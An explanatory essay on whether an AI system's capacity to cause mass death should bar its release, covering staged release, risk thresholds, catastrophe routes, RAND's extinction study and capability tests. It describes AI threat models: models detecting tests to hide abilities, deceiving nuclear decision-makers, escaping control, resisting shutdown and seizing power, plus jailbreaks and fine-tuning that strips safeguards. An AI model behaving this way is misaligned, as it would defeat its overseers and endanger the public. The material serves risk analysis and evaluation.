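# Whether an AI system's capability to kill a large share of the population should decide its release

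## What does it mean to let destructive capability decide release?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text, images and other data to do many kinds of work. It can write software, answer scientific questions, or plan a task and carry it out using other programs. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Z.ai in China build these models, and each company decides who may use its new models and on what terms. Release means making a system available to people outside the company that developed it, whether to a few chosen customers or to anyone with an internet connection.

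The skills that make a model useful can also make it dangerous. A model that helps scientists find new medicines might also help terrorists find new toxins (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. A larger worry is that some system will be able to kill a large share of humanity or help a person do it. That ability is the system's destructive capability, and the system has it whether or not anyone uses it. The harm considered here is a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within a few years.

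### A bar or a set of conditions

A strict rule would forbid anyone from releasing an AI system that could kill a large share of the population, regardless of the developer's safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring, checks on who the users are) or the good the system might do in medicine. A weaker rule would let a developer release such a system, but only under conditions that become stricter as the danger grows, such as stronger safeguards or a smaller group of users.

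*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. This test is strict because it sets aside the chance that nobody will misuse the model and that it will behave well. The remedy is less strict, since it allows the developer to deploy the model once there are very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance of good behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company took a similar course in September 2026, when it judged that its model Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability and prescribed stronger safeguards for the release.

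The strict and weaker rules both forbid release when no available safeguard meets the conditions. The strict rule would then allow release only if the system itself changed, for example through retraining that removes the ability. Under the weaker rule, better filters or better defences in society might be enough.

The strict rule also has a gap, because it forbids release but not internal deployment, which is the use of a system by the developer's own staff and software. A company could therefore keep running a system on its own servers for years without being allowed to release it. The rule also needs to specify what a system is assumed to have access to when judging what it "could" do. A model that can do little harm in a chat window may be able to do a great deal with tools, money and access to other computers, which researchers call its affordances. Two people who accept the strict rule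 may disagree about whether it covers a given system because they imagine different affordances.

### Capability, tendency and risk

Arguments about release often run together what a system could do, what it tends to do, and how likely harm is once people, safeguards and defences come into the account. A laboratory freezer that holds a lethal virus makes the differences easier to see. What the virus could do to an unprotected population is a matter of its biology, and the lock on the door does not change it. How readily it passes from person to person, with nobody intending it, is something like a tendency. The risk to the town outside depends on both and on much besides: the airlocks, who holds the keys, whether any of them would carry a vial home, how much vaccine the hospitals have. Nobody would call the virus harmless because the freezer is locked, and nobody would evacuate the town either.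 (The comparison fails on one point. The public gains nothing when the virus gets out, and it may gain a lot from a released model.)

AI researchers make the same distinction between ability and tendency, which they call propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a single model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. Some experimental evidence supports treating the two separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes tests for four traits, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions outside one's competence. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in how well they performed. The experiment shows only that similarly capable systems can behave differently in ways a test can detect,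 and measuring risk aversion is very different from measuring whether a model would assist in a massacre.

How much weight a system's tendencies deserve depends on how the harm would come about. If the system acts on its own, its tendencies are almost all that matters. If a person wants to misuse it, what matters is its readiness to refuse, which the person may be able to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. A model that reliably refused harmful requests when its developer released it may therefore comply with them after someone else has altered it.

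Risk depends on more than capability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts a definition from safety engineering, in which risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. It also cites an older scheme that describes risk in terms of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Capability is one part of the scenario. Koessler and colleagues list others, including how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Tse and colleagues conclude that the same capability can be above or below an acceptable limit, depending on the resilience of the society that receives it.

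Koessler and colleagues report that in 2024, companies that set limits for their models mostly considered whether a capability might cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. The researchers think this is a mistake that can make limits too restrictive, because malicious people may never get access to the model, or defences may improve. A defender of the strict rule would call the same practice prudent. The disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate the likelihood well enough to rely on it.

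### The steps of release

In practice, developers release an AI system in stages, and each stage gives more people access and leaves the developer with less control. The decision about release is therefore more than a choice between yes and no.

| Step | Who can use the system | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and software | Watch, restrict or switch off every use |
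| Vetted testers | Selected security firms, researchers or public institutes | Limit the work to agreed tests and end access |
| Paid access through the developer's servers | Customers with an account, sometimes after identity checks | Filter requests, monitor use, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | The same, over far more users |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Very little, and no recall |

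Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) divides the scale slightly differently, into six levels from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes her last level as the publication of the weights, source code, training data and all other components, and rejects the choice between "open" and "closed" as a false dichotomy. At the closed end of the scale, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own precautions: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale for external deployment.

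Shevlane and colleagues describe safe deployment as a gradual process in which the developer exposes a model more widely as evidence of its safety builds up, partly from earlier small-scale use. This works as long as the developer can restrict access again. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so the developer can't change who has the model, whatever it learns later.

Still, the steps are an imperfect guide to danger. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, the decision to make a component available, from access, which also covers the resources and skill people need to use it. An easy-to-use chat interface can let a malicious person with few computer skills use a closed model. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models, however, takes expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the added danger from these models to come mainly from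 well-resourced actors. They also warn that one capable team can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else.

Decisions about releasing a single system can change within weeks, as they did for Z.ai's model GLM-5.3. The company presented it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published the weights on 28 August, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company gave wider access through its servers, and it released the weights last. They conclude that the useful question is often which release channel suits a model. They also argue that developers should set a lower capability limit for open weights, because a capability that is tolerable behind a company's servers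 can be too dangerous in open weights. Someone could consistently accept the strict rule for open weights and the weaker rule for the earlier stages.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Developers and regulators need a threshold for deciding when to act. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three quantities they can base it on.

- A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers. Training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk but easy to measure early, so it should serve as a first filter for models that need a closer look.
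- A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safety measures before going ahead. Capability tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to assess than risk itself, which makes it a suitable main trigger for safeguards.
- A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be, of the kind that regulators set for aircraft and nuclear plants. It is the ideal test in theory, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for it to decide alone.

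One recommendation is that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit without further protection, and then make its daily decisions by testing for those capabilities.

Their definition of a capability threshold already includes the weaker rule, because it lets a developer whose model is above the threshold proceed once adequate safety measures are in place. The strict rule removes that exception. It therefore keeps the flaws of using capability as a proxy for risk and rules out the usual way of correcting for them, which is to look at the safeguards.

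### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in February 2019, over a harm far smaller than mass death. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version. In May the company published a larger one, shared the two largest with partners in AI and security research, and named the method staged release, which means releasing a family of models gradually so that people have time to study each before the next. OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily users could get coherent text from each size, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would build the same thing.

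OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after first announcing it. By then outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models without any release. The case is poor evidence for or against withholding a model that could kill a large share of the population, though people sometimes cite it as an example of needless alarm. People can see and survive a flood of spam, but they would get no second chance after a global catastrophe. Anthropic took a similar approach in April 2026, when it kept its model Mythos from wide release while selected companies used it to strengthen their cyber-defences. The newspaper Mint compared this decision to OpenAI's in 2019.

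In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks, which are company policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Under these voluntary commitments, each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (text reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, 2024). Each also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risks below its thresholds.

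This rule is weaker because the "unless" makes a bar on release the last resort. In one respect the commitments go further than the strict rule, since that last resort covers development as well as deployment. They also let each company choose whether its thresholds measure capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or some mixture. Two signatories could therefore test similar models against quite different thresholds and both meet the commitments.

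### The facts an answer needs

Anyone who applies the strict rule has to know how large the harm could be and whether the system has the capability to cause it. Writers on the subject mean very different things by "extreme" harm. Shevlane and colleagues include harms that begin at tens of thousands of deaths, while a global catastrophe means roughly 800 million, and a threshold set at the lower figure would cover many more systems. Tests can also fail to detect the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before deployment.

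The weaker rule also requires knowing what release would change, compared both with keeping the system inside the company and with the tools people already have, and how likely the harm would then be. Likelihood should still count, even though it is the hardest of these facts to establish and the poor quality of present estimates is a fair argument for relying on capability instead. Even a rough estimate can distinguish a model run on monitored servers from the same model on a public download site. The strict rule cannot account for that difference unless it states which step of release it forbids.

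## How many deaths are at issue, and how could an AI system cause them?

Laws and company policies use words such as "catastrophic" and "severe" for harms of very different sizes. Most of these harms are far smaller than a global catastrophe, which would kill at least 820 million of the world's 8.2 billion people.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commit cyberattacks or crimes such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or that escape the control of their developer or user.

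New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act also adopts California's figure of more than 50 people.

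Companies and researchers use larger numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026 OpenAI still called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of humanity. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, considered only human extinction in a 2025 study, which the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

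| Scale of harm | Where it comes from | People affected in every billion |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | SB 53, California Legislature | About 6 |
| 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | RAISE Act as first passed, New York State Senate | About 12 |
| Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI | About 120 for each thousand victims |
| Death of at least 10% of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute | 100 million |
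| Extinction | RAND's study, described in Scientific American | 1 billion |

A global catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people as California's threshold requires, and at least 80,000 times as many as OpenAI's. The gap is wider in practice because the laws and OpenAI's policy also cover injuries and financial losses, so a cyberattack that caused large enough losses would meet their thresholds without killing anyone.

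The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin shows how low the legal figures are. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed thirteen people and injured thousands, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. If 38 of those injuries were serious, the attack harmed enough people to pass California's threshold. A global catastrophe would kill 63 million times as many people as the attack did.

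### Why the legal thresholds are so low

Lawmakers have good reasons to choose low death thresholds. SB 53 is meant partly to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, and to get timely reports of dangerous incidents to the authorities. A threshold of hundreds of millions of deaths would give no warning, because no incident would cross it until the catastrophe had already happened.

Low thresholds are also easier to apply. A court can establish after an incident whether it harmed more than 50 people, but it would be much harder to establish beforehand that a model could kill 820 million people rather than 80 million. The exact figure is partly a drafting choice. An earlier analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives it as more than 100 people, and the final law uses more than 50. By September 2025 the bill took a "very light-touch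 approach" based on transparency, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). A law that mainly requires companies to disclose information can use a low threshold because a false alarm does little harm.

The skills needed for a small attack are often useful for a large one. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen might contribute to an outbreak with fifty victims or to a pandemic, depending largely on how the pathogen spread. Skill at breaking into one electricity company's network may also help an attacker break into others. The overlap is weaker for poisons. Because they don't multiply after an attack, killing a thousand times as many people takes far more poison and many more ways to deliver it.

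These reasons support low thresholds for warnings and reports, but not for decisions about release. A ban that began at 50 victims would cover models whose worst plausible use was a single chemical attack. The public would lose the benefits of those models to prevent harm on a scale that societies have survived many times. New York's legislators came close to such a rule with a bill that originally prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm at the 100-victim level, but they dropped the prohibition in negotiations with the governor.

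A single low threshold also doesn't distinguish among the models above it. Suppose a developer's model crosses it this year, and next year's model could help kill millions. The threshold would give the developer no reason to treat the new model differently. OpenAI gave a related reason for its higher figure, saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. SB 53 allows this approach by letting companies set thresholds in several tiers. A strict bar on release would need its own tier, far above the figures in current law.

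### What 10% of humanity means

Past pandemics give some idea of the scale, though the older figures are rough. The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 15 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Estimates for the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 range from about 17 million to 100 million deaths. The most commonly cited figure, 50 million, was close to 3% of the world's population.

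The fourteenth-century Black Death is the only one of the three that may have killed 10% of humanity. By common estimates, it killed between a third and a half of all Europeans, or some 25 to 50 million people, when the world population was around 400 million. That is about 6% to 12% of humanity, before counting deaths in the Middle East and North Africa. A natural disease has therefore probably approached or crossed the threshold for a global catastrophe, in a world without vaccines, antibiotics or any understanding of infection.

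A disease that killed the same share of people as the 1918 influenza would cause about 230 million deaths today, well short of the 820 million, or 10% of the world population, that would count as a global catastrophe. Few people would accept the release of a system that could kill 230 million people because it could not kill 820 million. The 10% figure is useful for indicating the scale of harm under discussion, but it would be a poor cutoff for treating release as automatically acceptable.

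### Routes to mass death

Experts generally worry about people using very powerful AI as a weapon and about people losing control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) distinguishes six risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical harm. It traces the steps from initial hazard to eventual damage for each risk. This helps in thinking about destructive capability because a plan for mass killing can fail at any step, and many steps take more than intelligence.

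**An engineered pandemic** is the most plausible way for a small group to kill hundreds of millions of people, because a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker. A model might supply much of the knowledge, but someone would still have to obtain materials, do laboratory work and release the result. An AI system acting on its own initiative would need human helpers or capable robots to do this. A group that wants to kill on a vast scale may also lack the means. Aum Shinrikyo's ambitions often exceeded its abilities, as the Irregular Warfare Initiative notes. Testing is needed to find out how far an AI model could close that gap.

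An engineered disease could also fail to spread as its makers hoped. They could not test it on a whole population, and people would respond by isolating themselves, closing borders and developing vaccines. COVID-19 reached almost every country but killed about 0.2% of humanity, far less than 10%. Few groups would want an indiscriminate plague, since it would kill their own supporters too. Exceptions might include people who hold apocalyptic beliefs, see humanity as a blight on the environment or want to end all suffering by ending life.

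**Attacks on infrastructure.** One of Axios's scenarios is a cyberattack large enough to cripple the infrastructure that people depend on. Most of the deaths would be indirect, occurring because hospitals lost power, water treatment stopped, or food and medicine no longer reached people. An attacker would have to gain access to a great many separate systems and keep them out of action for weeks or months while engineers tried to restore them.

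Scale is the main difficulty in causing mass deaths through cyberattacks on infrastructure. Power and water companies use different equipment in different countries, some can run parts of their systems by hand, and undamaged regions can send help. No known cyberattack has killed anywhere near as many people as a major pandemic. To kill 10% of humanity, an attack would probably have to cause lasting physical damage or set off a wider collapse in food supplies or public order. A rogue AI system would also face the problem of depending on the same electricity and communications as its victims. Infrastructure attacks may be more dangerous as part of a larger plan, since they could slow the response to a pandemic or create confusion during a military crisis.

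**Nuclear escalation.** Nine countries already hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, so this route requires no new weapons. The obstacle is getting someone to use the existing ones. RAND considered three ways AI could contribute, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions. An AI system could deceive the people who make those decisions with false political messages or technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems if safeguards were weak.

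Escalation could also happen without anyone intending it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes automated systems that miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence, and rivals who see a conflict as all-or-nothing because AI is speeding up weapons development. In this setting, a model that knows little about weapons might still be dangerous if it has poor judgement and holds a trusted position.

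Nuclear escalation can stop early. An officer may distrust a warning, leaders may check it by other means, and a country that suffers one strike may not retaliate with its whole arsenal. A ban on public release would leave part of the danger in place, because a military could adopt a system without its public release. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

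**A system acting against human control.** If people lost control of an AI system, they could no longer stop it, but it would still need a way to cause deaths, perhaps one of the routes above. It would also need to plan over long periods, hide what it was doing, gain access to systems in the real world and resist being shut down. In September 2026 Axios reported that AI would have to get much better at these things before it posed such a threat, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios also noted recent cases in which AI agents had acted maliciously on their own.

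Such a system would also need computers, electricity and people or robots to maintain them, and any of these dependencies could give its opponents a way to stop it. But it might gradually overcome these dependencies by copying itself to other machines, earning or stealing money, and paying people who didn't know who they were working for. Some researchers also fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors faster than people can understand them. If that happened, a judgement about what a system could not do might soon be out of date.

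### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer's team at RAND tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to, so they studied capability rather than risk. They examined the threats of nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

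They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched every warhead, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities) would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to target everyone directly or to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

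Pathogens were harder to dismiss. The RAND team could not determine whether they were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he also thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

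The team concluded that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, but that much more potent greenhouse gases could if someone secretly produced a few hundred million tonnes of them. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and said it might refute their hypothesis, but they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

An AI system would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios, and Vermeer's team concluded that it would fail if it lacked even one:

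- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions from them
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident, but that the possibility is not absurd.

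Much of this reassurance applies only to extinction. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, many of them running power stations and data centres, so the AI would not need to survive without them. It also would not need to find the last isolated communities. No one would have to intend the deaths, since a nuclear war that began by mistake could kill hundreds of millions. A person who misused the system could supply the objective and some of the physical access. Of the four requirements, only access to the physical world and the ability to get past human defences would remain, both in a weaker form. RAND's study is therefore good evidence that killing everyone is hard, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to kill a large share of the population.

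### Combining the routes

RAND's researchers mostly examined each threat separately, but they accepted that a capable adversary might use several together. For example, a pathogen would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes then hit the remaining population centres. They also noted that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that people cannot reliably predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. A commenter on the article replied that even a very intelligent system would have limited tools, and that critics should describe at least one strategy RAND had missed. A list of known methods cannot prove that no others exist,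 but an appeal to unknown methods gives a developer nothing to test for and would apply to any sufficiently advanced system.

Combining methods also creates problems for the attacker, because each method requires its own materials and access and gives the authorities another chance to notice. The methods can also interfere with each other. A nuclear war would disrupt the travel that spreads a disease, and the collapse of the electricity grid could shut down the AI that caused it. Combining methods helps most when one weakens the defences against another, as when a cyberattack disables hospitals during an epidemic.

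The Observatory's stronger argument is that an AI could gain control of humanity without first killing most people. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000, and the Netherlands then surrendered. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. It might not need robots, because it could hire or deceive people to do the physical work.

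The Dutch example probably makes a takeover look too easy. Germany had already invaded with a large army, was threatening to bomb other cities, and had soldiers there to occupy the country after the surrender. An AI would need some equivalent of that army and would have to win in many countries at once. Still, RAND's method has a real gap, because RAND measured how hard it would be to kill everyone directly but did not examine how few deaths a takeover might require.

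If the Observatory is right, long-term planning, persuasion, deception and skill at gaining access to computers could together be more dangerous than expert knowledge of biology. Testers would then have to look for these general abilities as well as for help with specific weapons. That would make a strict bar on release much harder to define, because customers also want planning, persuasion and computer skills from an ordinary AI assistant.

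## How can testers tell whether a system has such a capability?

The most direct test of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction would be to ask people to build one with its help. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes an experiment in which testers would recruit determined, fairly talented people with some time and money but no relevant training, and tell them to make and release a particular chemical or biological weapon. One group would have the AI model, and a control group would have only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run this experiment, because any participant who succeeded would release a weapon.

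Testers set safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one and infer from the results whether the system has the capability. The safe task always differs from the dangerous one in some way, so most disputes about these tests are about how much the difference matters.

### From exam questions to limit evals

The cheapest substitute is a set of questions with known answers, which a computer can put to a model and mark. These tests measure knowledge, and someone who knows how a procedure works may still be unable to carry it out. Karnofsky points out that a model that answers questions about weapons correctly may be far from able to guide an amateur through making one.

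In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, follow up on vague answers and judge whether its advice would work. They can notice a useful hint that no exam would cover. But an expert may correct a flawed instruction without realising that a novice would be stuck.

Red-teamers also test safeguards, which is different from testing capability. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The later models are harder to jailbreak, but they may be no less dangerous once their safeguards are bypassed. Testers often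 switch the safeguards off when they want to measure capability.

Simulated tasks require the model to act. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, it has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that these exercises are often unrealistic and take little account of defenders' monitoring. UK AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. Simulation suits cyberattacks because breaking into a copy of a network requires much the same skills as breaking into the original. It suits biology less well, since someone still has to do the laboratory work. Testing how much a model helps with that work requires a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results.

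Karnofsky uses the term "limit evals" for the hardest evaluations that testers could in principle run and use for important decisions. In one example, a model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. In another, cyber specialists like those a moderately funded state employs use a model to try to attack consenting organisations in ways that only the best intelligence services have managed. There is a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

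A limit eval is useful even before anyone runs it, because testers can use it to decide what easier-to-run tests should measure. If a model cannot do something the limit eval requires, such as identifying the right materials for a harmless version of the task, it will probably fail the whole eval. A model that passes one of the easier-to-run tests may still fail the limit eval, so as models improve, testers have to move on to tests that are harder to run.

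Even a limit eval tests for much less than the ability to cause a global catastrophe. Karnofsky looked for capabilities with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, and a disaster could do that much damage with far fewer deaths than a global catastrophe.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

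The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

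The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they expected. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

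The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, given their model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, which includes a slight disadvantage as well as a considerable advantage. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test specified in advance. But it makes a tenfold improvement at a typical task very unlikely for these participants using these models.

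The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and more of the AI group were still on course at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in December 2025 that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. That claim is compatible with the trial if AI helps with some tasks, but too unevenly to get many novices through a long sequence of them.

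The trial is also a poor guide to what the most dangerous users could do. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and equipment that the researchers supplied, and combine the separate tasks into one project. But the participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for four hours a day, and a trained team with more time might get much more from the same models. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

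### Simulated attacks on computer networks

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs in the results published in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

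| Results published | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial systems | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
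| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, after a technical fault stopped a twelfth |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacker in "The Last Ones" starts with access to the network and meets no active defenders or defensive software. The test also doesn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded in April only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

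The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls, automated protection on the computers and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Its staff predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two of OpenAI's models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

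Zero Energy is still easier than many real targets. No security team watched the network or responded to the attack, one important Windows protection was off, and there were no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than the designers intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

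These results are strong evidence of skill at breaking into networks. They are much weaker evidence of a capability to cause mass death, which would probably require long and widespread disruption. None of the three ranges tests whether a model could cause that.

### How much a few trials can prove

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%. That is close to the 5% cutoff used for 95% confidence, so testers can't rule out success rates below about 5%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* failures and no successes, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by *n*.

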